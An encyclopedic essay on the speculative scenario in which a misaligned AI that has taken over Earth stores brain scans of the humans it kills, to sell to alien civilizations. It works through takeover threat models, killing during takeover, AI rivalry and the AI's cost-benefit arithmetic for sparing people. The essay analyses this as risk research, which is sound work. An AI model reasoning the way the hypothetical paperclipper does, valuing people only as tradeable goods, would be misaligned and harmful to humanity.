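# Stored human minds as goods in trade between a misaligned AI and alien civilizations

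## The idea and the scenario behind it

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI have suggested that an AI that seized control of Earth might record human brains and keep the recordings in case it later met aliens who would buy them. The suggestion is part of a longer debate over whether such a takeover would kill everyone. Those who think it would kill everyone usually argue that an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to spare them. The possibility of selling human minds to aliens would give it a reason.

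A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. The standard example is the paperclipper, an AI whose only goal is more paperclips and that values humans only as a means to them. The misaligned AIs discussed here are able to take power from humans. Takeover means that such AIs gain effectively all power over Earth's civilization. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt excludes cases where the AIs pay humans for that power and then largely keep their side of the deal. A brain scan is a stored record of a brain, detailed enough in principle to restore the person. An emulation is a brain scan that a computer is running. When the emulation is paused, only the stored scan remains.

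Suppose a laboratory builds a paperclipper far more capable than any human, and it takes over. Before clearing the planet for factories, it scans the brains of some or all living people and stores the scans. It destroys their bodies along with the rest of the biosphere. Its probes carry copies of the scans through space for a very long time, until they reach alien territory and offer the scans for trade. Some of the aliens feel sorry for humanity and give matter and energy in exchange, or make paperclips. They then run the scans, and several billion people wake up in alien territory, remembering nothing after their last day on Earth.

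The paperclipper is the seller, and the alien civilization, or an AI acting for it, is the buyer. The seller doesn't need to care about people, and it has ordinary reasons to get rid of them. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives several: living things can be used as fuel, an AI that uses up the Sun's output leaves Earth to freeze, and a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. These reasons apply to living bodies on a planet. Stored scans use no sunlight and can't build a rival, so an AI could act on all of these reasons and still keep the scans.

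### Where the idea came from

Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, published an early version of the idea in *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), which offers any AI that reads it about forty arguments that even a paperclipper gains by preserving humanity. His summary of that version mentions humans as workers, and as material for simulations of the past that would help an AI work out why nobody has seen any aliens. It also proposes a general pact of good behaviour that includes aliens, but doesn't mention selling human minds to them. The September 2021 version (Turchin, 2021) briefly suggests that the AI could keep some humans as an asset and trade information about them with any alien AIs it met. It also advises an AI set on killing everyone to do it reversibly, by freezing or scanning their brains. The idea may well be older.

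A reader of the 2017 summary objected that an AI would discount arguments from someone with an obvious interest in staying alive. Turchin replied in part that it would be fine if the AI reached the same conclusions without reading him. That reply seems right, at least for the sale, because the decision would depend on the AI's own estimate of what a buyer would pay, and pleas from the minds being sold should not change that estimate much.

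The version later writers discuss came out of a 2022 argument about logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Such agents cooperate in some situations where others would not, and a few people concluded that a paperclip-maximizing AI built this way would leave humanity some stars as a courtesy. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that it cooperates when cooperating gets it more paperclips. Humans who launch such an AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them give it no reason to repay.

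Soares left open one possibility, that the paperclipper might save scans of human brains in case an advanced civilization later wanted to buy them. Friendly buyers might then give the restored people a little room to live in. He refused to call this a trade between humanity and the AI. Humanity would already have lost everything it could have reached in space and would be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers.

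The sale came up again in 2023, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that sparing humanity would take such a small share of an AI's resources that even a very weak reason could be enough. Soares agreed that an AI selling saved brain-states to alien trading partners was "plausible". He said he had left it out because people who ask why an AI would kill them want to know why it would not leave them alone, and are not thinking about aliens who might pay to put them in a zoo.

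This was a modest concession. Soares said he had hardly tried to work out whether the zoo was more likely than oblivion, because either outcome mattered little to him compared with losing the endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that an Earth-born civilization could ever reach. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought the difference mattered a good deal. He argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who ends up with the galaxies, and that telling them they will almost certainly be killed would mislead them if it is false.

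Greenblatt later included the idea in a longer list of reasons a misaligned AI might have some small motive to keep people alive. The AI might care a little itself, or someone else with power might compensate it. The second kind of reason includes trade with aliens the AI meets and arrangements with agents it never meets. He thought it very likely that powerful beings who care about such things exist somewhere, but he did not assume that the AI would respond to all these inducements, and he ran out of time before examining any of them closely.

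Greenblatt also tentatively suggested that trade with aliens could give an AI a reason to harm people, since someone might pay it to carry out a threat against them. He considered active motives to kill humans unlikely in general, and could not see why anyone would want an AI to act on this one. Still, the possibility is a useful check on the hopeful version of the scenario, because an AI that cares only about paperclips would have no preference among its customers.

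Greenblatt's outsiders pay for people to stay alive, whereas the buyers in Soares's version pay for records of people who are already dead in the ordinary sense. The AI has to choose whether to keep living people or records before it has met any buyer, and records take far fewer resources to keep. So two people can agree that a misaligned AI "might not kill everyone" while one pictures survivors living under guard on Earth and the other pictures recorded minds on a storage device.

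### Trading with humans and trading in them

A more familiar hope is that an AI would trade with humans directly. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. If they could, they could offer a plate of honey in the garden in return for an empty kitchen, and both sides would gain. An AI, by contrast, can talk to humans. Soares replied that an AI able to rearrange matter at will could take a human apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces. He pointed to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived.

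The hope rests on a theorem, Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in 6 hours and fifteen buns in 4. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants thirty hot dogs and thirty buns and makes them alone, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes thirty extra buns and trades them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

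The arithmetic assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they have. It compares trade with no trade, not with taking Sylvania's land and putting something more productive on it. This happened to the horses, which could still pull a cart but whose work no longer covered the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it and could not get it more cheaply elsewhere.

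Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, defends a more hopeful view with a formal model. His AI wants zinc, which humans own and mine, and puts no weight on human welfare. If humans can punish theft at a cost they are willing to bear, the AI buys its zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, and humans can move to a rival's territory, it skims a little so that they stay. If it has no rivals either, it can take everything once, and get a meagre yield ever after from people with no reason to work, or it can tax them moderately for good. Write S for the one-time haul, s for the meagre later yield, T for the yearly tax, and δ for the weight that the AI puts on next year relative to this one. It prefers taxing when

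δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if the haul is 100, the later yield 10 and the tax 40, the AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to meet such thresholds. Even an AI with a single chance to grab may pay for zinc in advance, because humans can threaten to dig no more than they need, and nobody can steal zinc that is still in the ground. In his account, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI does not care about the future.

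The model shows that superior strength alone does not determine whether the AI will trade or seize, but it leaves out the possibility of replacing the humans. After seizing everything, the AI might put its own machines in the mines, where they yield R a year. If R is at least as large as T, seizure is better for the AI at every value of δ, since it gets more at the start and no less afterwards. If the machines cost something to build and R is larger than T, patience makes things worse for the humans, because a patient AI gives less weight to the initial expense. Thompson expects human labour to stay useful because the AI would have more valuable uses for its computing power than mining zinc. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it fails for the same reason. Much of the disagreement between Thompson and Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether machines could do the work for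 less than it costs to leave humans the land, energy and goods they live on. If the AI can cross interstellar space, its machines probably could.

None of this applies to the sale of stored minds, because the buyer is paying for the people themselves, or for the knowledge that they are safe, rather than for their work. Machines that dig better than humans are no substitute, and only the seller has the minds of people who actually lived on Earth. Yudkowsky's biscuit test therefore supports the trade, provided the buyer cares whether the minds are genuine. Destroying the minds is also final, unlike leaving labour idle. Turchin noted that preserving the information in a human being may take few resources, while reconstructing it later could be almost impossible.

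In exchange, humans lose any part in the bargain. Thompson's miners can withhold zinc and can sometimes leave, but a scan can't do either, and no one consults the person it records about the price or the customer. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved humanity would have reason to provide food, healthcare and education, because healthy and educated slaves produce more. A seller of scans has no such reason, because it only needs to keep them in whatever condition the buyer will accept, which need not involve anyone being conscious in the meantime.

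A related proposal also relies on aliens but involves no sale. According to *warning aliens about the dangerous ai we might create*, humans could message other civilizations, asking them to treat any AI better if it had treated its creators well and promising to do the same for AIs those civilizations create. An AI that believed aliens followed such a rule would want witnesses to its good conduct, and giving people decent lives on Earth would be one way to get them, whereas an AI selling stored minds would only need to deliver the minds.

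### The chain of conditions

Five things have to happen for a stored human to wake up in alien territory. First, the AI has to scan people before it destroys their brains, possibly during the busiest period of its existence, and preserve the files until it finds a buyer. Second, it has to meet or exchange signals with another civilization before cosmic expansion puts them out of each other's reach. Third, someone in that civilization has to want human minds more than the other things the same payment would buy. Fourth, the buyer has to be convinced that the minds came from real people, even though it never saw Earth and knows the AI could invent eight billion people if that were profitable. Fifth, the buyer has to deliver payment in a form the AI values, with no court to enforce the deal.

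The seller controls only the first of these steps, and must take it without knowing whether the other four will happen. If each of those four has an even chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, the whole sequence succeeds about 6 percent of the time. An AI that can store the files using almost no resources may think that chance is well worth taking, but the people in the files would face a 94 percent chance that the sale never goes through.

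The first condition also depends on the AI expecting the later ones to be met. An AI that expects its files to fail inspection, or expects buyers to take them without paying, has no commercial reason to scan anyone.

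## What it costs to keep human minds, and when a seller would pay

An AI that keeps human minds for sale spends something now for the chance of a payment later. Call the cost of keeping the minds c, the price P, and the chance that a sale goes all the way through p. Both c and P are shares of the endowment, so c = 0.01 means one percent of it. An AI that wants as many resources as possible should keep the minds if

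p × P > c.

A paperclipper could follow this rule without any concern for humans. Suppose the matter needed to keep the minds would make 1,000 paperclips, and there is a 1% chance that aliens will give it enough matter for a million in exchange. On average, it gets 10,000 paperclips for the 1,000 it gives up. The rule assumes that each extra bit of matter is worth as much as the last, which fits a paperclipper. It also leaves out how long the matter takes to arrive, which would matter to an impatient AI.

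People sometimes argue more loosely that an AI would keep humans because doing so takes so few resources. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objected that a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends all the grocery money on peaches, rather than one percent of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and he agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter wouldn't do so. The small share is therefore not enough reason for a paperclipper to keep humans. It will give up a trillionth of its resources only if it expects to get more than a trillionth back.

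### What the seller could keep

Human writing and human genomes need the least storage. A genome is about three billion letters long and each letter takes two bits, so the genomes of everyone alive come to about 6 × 10¹⁸ bytes. An AI trained on human text already has much of the writing. With both, a buyer could grow new humans and teach them English, but could not bring back anyone who had lived on Earth, because a genome contains no memories. This might satisfy buyers who wanted the species, but not buyers who wanted the people themselves.

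Recording minds takes far more space, and the amount depends on the level of detail. Researchers in whole brain emulation estimate it by multiplying the number of parts to be recorded by the bytes each part needs. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ connections between them. Each connection needs four bytes for where it leads and four for its state, so the whole network takes 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes. The total grows quickly once the record includes the chemistry inside each neuron. The weights in the table assume that the AI needs a million carbon atoms to store one byte. DNA needs only a few hundred, so this assumption is probably too pessimistic for an AI that can build starships.

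| What the record lists | Bytes for one brain | Bytes for eight billion | Weight for eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every connection between neurons, with its state | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 tonnes |
| Electrical state of every small segment of every neuron | 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 tonnes |
| Amounts of about 100 substances in each segment | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 160,000 tonnes |
| States and positions of the proteins in each segment | 10²¹ | 8 × 10³⁰ | 160 million tonnes |
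| Every molecule, with its position and velocity | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³⁶ | 50 trillion tonnes |

A record of every molecule would weigh about 6,000 tonnes per person. The brain weighs 1.4 kilograms, so a seller who needed that much detail would do better to keep the brain. Specialists at a workshop on emulation mostly expected that the network of connections would be enough, perhaps with some of the chemistry. Part of the remaining dispute is about what a copy would need in order to have experiences. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and perhaps reviving people, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Some researchers think it is enough to capture what each relevant component does with its inputs. Others think the copy needs the same physical interactions as a living brain, which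 might take special hardware. The buyer would pay for most of that hardware, since the seller never has to run the minds.

These quantities are daunting for human laboratories, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists data storage separately among the methods the field needs. They are tiny for an AI that takes planets apart. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the mass and energy of everything that a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect at about 10⁵³ kg. About 69 percent of this is dark energy, and 98 percent of the matter is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be unusable. That leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kg. An archive of 1,600 tonnes is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ of that, and putting a copy in each of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach would use about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ in total. An archive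 this heavy would burden a light probe, but the seller could send it later in slower ships, or by radio once the first probes had built a receiver.

A sample would cost even less. Records of 8,000 people, one in a million, would weigh about 1.6 kilograms at the second level of detail in the table. Whether a sample is more profitable depends on the buyer. A collector might pay nearly as much for 8,000 people as for eight billion, but a buyer who pities the dead may pay for each person. The seller should keep adding people until the next one would add less to p × P than to c.

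### Why delay is the main cost

Scanning people takes time and machinery, and an AI at the start of its expansion is short of both. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away from Earth, and Ord calculates that light sent today will never reach those more than 16.5 billion light years away. Each year the AI waits, the sphere of galaxies it can reach shrinks by about one part in five billion, or three galaxies. The proportion is nearly the same for ships travelling at anything from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but they will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as starlight. This loss hardly matters if the AI has a better way of getting energy from matter, such as dropping it into black holes.

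Greenblatt's estimates rest on the same idea. He guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources as a result. At Ord's rate, a year's delay loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of those resources and a month's delay about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, both within Greenblatt's bound. For keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds, he suggests a loss of something like a trillionth, or possibly less, which at Ord's rate equals a delay of about 44 hours. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, put the loss from sparing humanity between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought a month's delay more likely than a year's, and that MIRI's view of how fast AI will develop implied a delay of only hours or days.

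| Delay | Share of the endowment lost | Price needed if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 400 galaxies |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 33 galaxies |
| One day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1 galaxy |
| One second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | between 600,000 and 60 million stars |

Ord's figures are for a universe with no other civilizations, but the seller hopes to find alien buyers. Suppose an alien civilization starts at the same time from a distance of D light years, both sides spread at a fraction f of the speed of light, and each keeps what it reaches first. They meet halfway, at D/2. If the seller starts a year late, the meeting point moves f/2 light years towards it, so it loses a fraction f/D of its territory's radius and about 3f/D of the volume. With D at a billion light years and f close to 1, a year's delay loses the seller about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of its territory, which is some fifteen times Ord's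 figure and more than Greenblatt's billionth. A trillionth would then cover a delay of only about three hours. So the seller loses more by stopping to scan people when it has neighbours close enough to be good customers.

Suppose the cost c is Greenblatt's trillionth, or 10⁻¹², and p is 1 percent. Then P must exceed 10⁻¹² ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰ of the endowment. Soares has put a single star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, which makes the minimum price about 10¹⁴ star systems. Ord counts only 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, so each star is a larger share and the minimum price is 10¹¹ to 10¹³ stars. As a share of his 20 billion galaxies, it is two galaxies. That is a lot to ask, even of aliens who feel sorry for us.

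Suppose the buyer offers one star system, which would be a spacious home for eight billion people. At Soares's figure, P is 10⁻²⁴, so with the same 1 percent chance the seller can justify giving up only 10⁻²⁶ of the endowment. At Ord's rate of loss, that covers 1.6 billionths of a second of delay. Soares's largest estimate of a star's share raises this to 1.6 millionths of a second. Limiting ships to a tenth of the speed of light would have the same effect, because the endowment would be a thousand times smaller and each star's share of it a thousand times larger.

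Storing a copy of the archive in every reachable galaxy costs 5 × 10⁻³⁵, about 200 million times less than the 10⁻²⁶ that the offer of one star system justifies. An AI that could make the scans without delaying its expansion should therefore make them, even for a modest price and a poor chance of a sale. If scanning delays the expansion by one second, the offer of one star system is far too small to justify it. The argument about cost therefore depends mostly on whether the AI can scan people without causing a delay.

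### Preserving brains first and scanning them later

A given amount of scanning uses the largest share of an AI's industry just after takeover, when that industry is smallest. Suppose the industry doubles every T years and the AI uses up a share e of it, once, on scanning. This delays the industry's growth by T × log₂(1/(1 − e)) years, or about 1.44 × e × T for small e. If T is one year and scanning everyone takes 1 percent of the industry, the delay is about five days and the cost about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the AI waits twenty doublings, its industry is a million times larger and the same work delays it by less than half a second, which costs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Scanning a one-in-a-million sample at the start would cost about the same. Once the first probes have left, scanning on Earth needn't delay the expansion at all.

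People's brains won't last twenty years after death unless someone preserves them. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation fixes the brain's proteins in place with chemicals and then stores the brain at a low temperature. Eight billion brains would weigh about 11 million tonnes. That is more than the scans in the first three rows of the table of records, but only 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ of the usable matter.

The method stops all activity in the brain, so it works only if the remaining structure is enough to preserve the mind. Some evidence suggests it could be. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the subject, cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients come out without much damage to their long-term memory or personality, and avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept theirs. Short-term memory probably depends on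 the activity itself, so a preserved person would likely lose the last moments before the procedure.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about brains preserved in this way, assuming flawless preservation. The median estimate was 41 percent for the chance that such a brain keeps enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers to that question clustered around 10 and 75 percent, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median. The median was 40 percent for the chance that someone could build an emulation that reproduced the individual's long-term memories, using the preserved structure and only general recordings from other members of the species. It rose to 62 percent if researchers had recorded that individual's brain while it was alive. Only 7 percent of the conference attendees and 12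 percent of the memory specialists contacted for the survey replied.

Doctors were more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with the brain's structure intact down to the connections between neurons. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day. When asked more generally, 27.9 percent found revival plausible and 47.0 percent implausible. Both surveys have an author from the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer.

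These doubts lower p, since a record that has lost the person is harder to sell as that person. If the chance that the record is good is 40 percent, the price must be 2.5 times higher to compensate, and at 25.5 percent about four times higher. That correction is small when estimates of the price differ by many factors of ten, though the difference between 25 and 62 percent would matter a great deal to the people in the archive. The AI would know the odds better than the people who answered, because it could preserve a few brains and try to read them. It could also improve the odds by recording a small number of living brains in great detail before preserving them, then using those recordings as a guide to the others.

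Preserving brains also lets the AI put off decisions. Early on it doesn't know how near the aliens are, or how much detail they would want. Suppose there is one chance in fifty that its probes eventually find a civilization, and an even chance of a sale if they do, which makes p 1 percent. If the AI preserves the brains, it has to pay for scanning only in the one case in fifty where it finds a civilization, instead of in all fifty. If the price is 10⁻¹⁰, scanning immediately costs 3 × 10⁻¹² and preserving costs a tenth as much, then the expected payment is 10⁻¹², which is enough to justify preserving but not immediate scanning. The AI can also scan a preserved brain more finely if a buyer asks, whereas if it kept only a scan that left out the proteins, it couldn't add them later.

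This option value is real but limited, since it is worth only as much as the decisions it leaves open. Preserving eight billion people would also be a huge job, because the chemicals have to reach the whole brain through its blood vessels, and clots start to block these soon after the heart stops. If the AI can't do this for everyone, it could preserve a few thousand people and keep most of its options open with very little effort.

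### Impatience, rivals and killing during takeover

An impatient AI might refuse a sale that the rule recommends. Suppose it values resources a fraction r less for each year it has to wait for them, and payment arrives in a billion years. The payment then counts for about e^(−r × 10⁹) of its face value. If r is one in a billion, that is 37 percent. If r is one in a million, it is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, and no buyer could pay enough. Thompson's example of an AI choosing between taxing and seizing requires the AI to value next year's resources at two thirds or more of this year's. To store minds for the price of one star system, the AI would have to value them at 0.99999998 or more of this year's. Impatience also increases the loss from delay, since each year of waiting takes away roughly r of the value of everything, in addition to the lost galaxies. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less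 likely to take over, because much of the prize may have lost its value to them by the time they finish, and more likely to accept a deal from humans.

Rivalry between AIs could increase the loss from scanning far more than impatience would. Suppose two AIs have equal industries, growing at the same rate, and will eventually divide the endowment in proportion to the size of their industries. If one spends 1 percent of its industry on scanning, it ends up with 0.99/1.99 of the endowment instead of half, a loss of about 0.25 percent of the endowment. With a 1 percent chance of a sale, the price would have to be a quarter of the endowment to make up for that loss. An AI without rivals would lose only 3 × 10⁻¹² of the endowment by the same spending. Christiano made the same point about conflict generally, arguing that moving a few days faster gains a whole society almost nothing but can give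 one contender a much larger share. He thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. If the AIs can agree that each will spend the same on the archive, or if one of them wins quickly, the loss from scanning becomes small again, but there may be no humans left to scan by then.

The takeover itself may kill people before the AI has any chance to preserve them. Greenblatt guesses that, leaving aside cases where industrial expansion causes extinction, takeover would kill about a quarter of people in expectation, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Those killed by a pandemic or war would mostly be useless to a seller within hours. Sparing them could endanger the takeover as well as delay it. If a gentler method raised the AI's chance of failure by only one in a million, c would be about 10⁻⁶, and at p = 1 percent the price would have to exceed 10⁻⁴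 of the endowment, about two million galaxies, which anyone is unlikely to pay. Christiano, however, argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. That seems right for an AI that has already won. A weaker AI that is still fighting would have more reason to kill people first and less time to think about aliens, though even then a few thousand survivors would be enough for a sample.

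Greenblatt also points out that humans and their organizations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources and are unlike anything else they are doing. An AI might likewise know that an archive was worth keeping and still fail to keep it. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely. An AI running an industrial expansion across a solar system may be better at small tasks than a government department is.

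### Tiny chances and countless buyers

The possibility of an enormous price or countless buyers is not enough reason to keep something that has only a minute chance of selling. If it were, the AI should keep every beetle and every pebble as well as every person.

The expected income from selling copies of the archive is too small to justify delaying expansion. Suppose each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies had a buyer with a 1 percent chance of paying one star system for a copy. At Soares's figure for a star system, the expected income would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the endowment, enough to cover about half a minute of delay. Using Ord's lowest count of stars, which makes each one worth the most, raises this to about nine hours. Both figures are too generous, since buyers in every galaxy would already own most of what the seller hoped to reach. A single rich buyer might pay more, but if nobody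 pays more than the equivalent of the seller's whole endowment, then P is at most 1, and a cost of 10⁻¹² is not worth paying when p is below 10⁻¹².

The argument mostly succeeds as a reason for storage, and this seems acceptable. At a cost of 10⁻³⁵ or less, an AI probably should keep beetle genomes, maps of the continents and a good deal of music. Pebbles would fetch no price, because a buyer can make its own. Things that nobody could make again without the record are worth a little storage space, and human minds rank high among them.

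Some civilizations might treat an archive of eight billion dead people as evidence of a crime and refuse to deal with the AI, or attack it. A one-in-a-billion chance of a sale is a reason to keep the archive only if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss from such reactions. The AI could reduce this risk by not revealing the archive until it had learned something about the civilization it was dealing with.

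## Whether and when contact would come

The chance of selling the archive, p, can't be higher than the chance that the seller meets another civilization or exchanges signals with one, and estimates of that chance run from about 15 percent to near certainty. The people who make these estimates mostly agree about the astronomy but disagree about how easily life begins and what we should conclude from our own existence.

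### Whom the seller could ever meet

Light sent today can never get farther than Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years, which cosmologists call the event horizon. The limit exists because the expansion of space is speeding up. This distance and the others below are based on where galaxies are today. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the horizon lies at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from there reaches us with its wavelength stretched by a factor of 2.8. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a tiny patch of sky, are already beyond it. We see them as they were billions of years ago, and the light they emit now will never reach us.

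The AI could see many places it can never trade with. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook estimates that anyone starting from Earth can affect about 4.5 percent of the volume of the observable universe.

Two civilizations can meet even if neither could cross the whole gap between them. If both have already started spreading at close to the speed of light, their frontiers can touch when their home planets are almost 33 billion light years apart. Reach falls in proportion to speed, so a seller limited to half the speed of light can reach only an eighth of the volume. Conversation has a shorter range than travel because a reply has to come back. Light sent now can never get farther than 16.5 billion light years, so a question and its answer can cross a gap of at most 8.25 billion. The seller would do better to bargain at the frontier,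 where its probes and the buyer's might be only a few light years apart. It would also collect its payment there and might never bring any of it back to Earth, which wouldn't matter to an AI that values paperclips equally wherever they are.

Cook calculates that a civilization's expansion stops by around 150 billion years, whatever the speed of its ships. After that, travel is possible only within structures that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way. These limits assume that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, keeps its present density. Brian Lacki points out in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) that the horizon would collapse if dark energy grew stronger over time, and that some other models of the universe have no event horizon.

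### A model of expanding civilizations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, gives the best-known estimate of when contact would come. It models "grabby" civilizations, which spread in every direction at one constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop when they meet each other. No new ones arise in territory that is already occupied. A paperclipper that has taken over Earth and is sending out probes fits this description, so the model covers the seller as well as its customers. Some of the customers might also be AIs that destroyed the civilizations that built them before expanding.

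Three numbers determine everything else in the model. The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given place by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)^h, provided no other civilization has got there first. The power h sets how steeply that chance rises with time, and the timescale k sets how common grabby civilizations are. The third number, s, is the speed at which they all spread.

The estimate of h comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. In this model, life must get through h hard steps before it can build a civilization, and each step would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable, so nearly all planets fail. The chance of completing all the steps in a time T is proportional to T^h, so if h is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. On the few planets that succeed, the average time for each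 step and the average time left over at the end are both about T/(h + 1), however difficult the steps were. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life out of a window of about 5.4 billion, which gives 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. The same equations describe cancer, in which one cell must acquire several unlikely mutations, and they fit the timing of human cancers.

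To estimate k, they treat humanity's present date as a typical date for a grabby civilization to start. The estimate works even if humans never become grabby. They compare it to judging, on a strange planet, that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half a metre, and concluding without jumping that gravity there is about as strong as on Mars. If h is at least 3, our date gives the rate to within about a factor of two.

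Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, because we see none of their territories in the sky. In their model, grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one starts. If they spread slowly, we should see some of their territories as enormous patches, typically much wider than the full moon. Faster civilizations are harder to see because they arrive sooner after their light does. Ignoring cosmic expansion, light from a civilization that starts d light years away arrives after d years, and its ships arrive after d/s years, where s is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Anyone living here has d(1/s − 1) years to see it coming. For a start one billion light years away, that is 9 billion years at a tenth of the speed of light and about 110 million years at nine tenths.

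The argument that grabby civilizations exist rests on how early humanity appeared. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, the power law implies that most advanced life would appear on them, and most of their time is still to come. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humanity would then be strangely early. Grabby civilizations would explain this by filling the universe long before most of that life had time to appear, so any civilization that still finds itself in empty space, as ours does, must have appeared before then.

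A rival explanation is that most planets of small, long-lived stars are lifeless. Many keep one face permanently towards the star, and flares may strip their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explains why we appeared when we did only if it rules out life around nearly all small stars, and that it assumes life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Most of the problems would hardly matter on an ocean world. The reply is reasonable, but nobody has found life on any planet except Earth.

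From the three estimates, they conclude that grabby civilizations hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe today, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They count about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.3 billion light years on a side. At that density, civilizations with territories of these sizes would start roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light years from their neighbours. The waits below are the times from a civilization's start to its first meeting with another in two of their scenarios.

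| Waiting time until the first meeting | Half the speed of light, h = 6 | Three quarters of the speed of light, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of civilizations wait less than | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25 percent wait less than | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75 percent wait less than | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

In the slower scenario, at least three quarters of civilizations can already see another one when they start. We can't see any, which is a reason to give the faster scenario more weight.

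The seller would have much less territory in this crowded universe. Even 30 million galaxies is only about 0.15 percent of the 20 billion that Ord counts within reach of Earth.

### The case that nobody is there

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an AI hoping to sell stored minds much less reason to expect buyers. The paradox is that we would expect a galaxy with so many stars to contain other civilizations, yet we have found no sign of them. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets on which life begins, and the average lifetime of a detectable civilization. Most people who use it put in a single best guess for each factor.

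A toy example shows how using a single value for each uncertain factor can mislead. Suppose the chance of a civilization at any one star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make civilizations very rare and such combinations aren't unusual.

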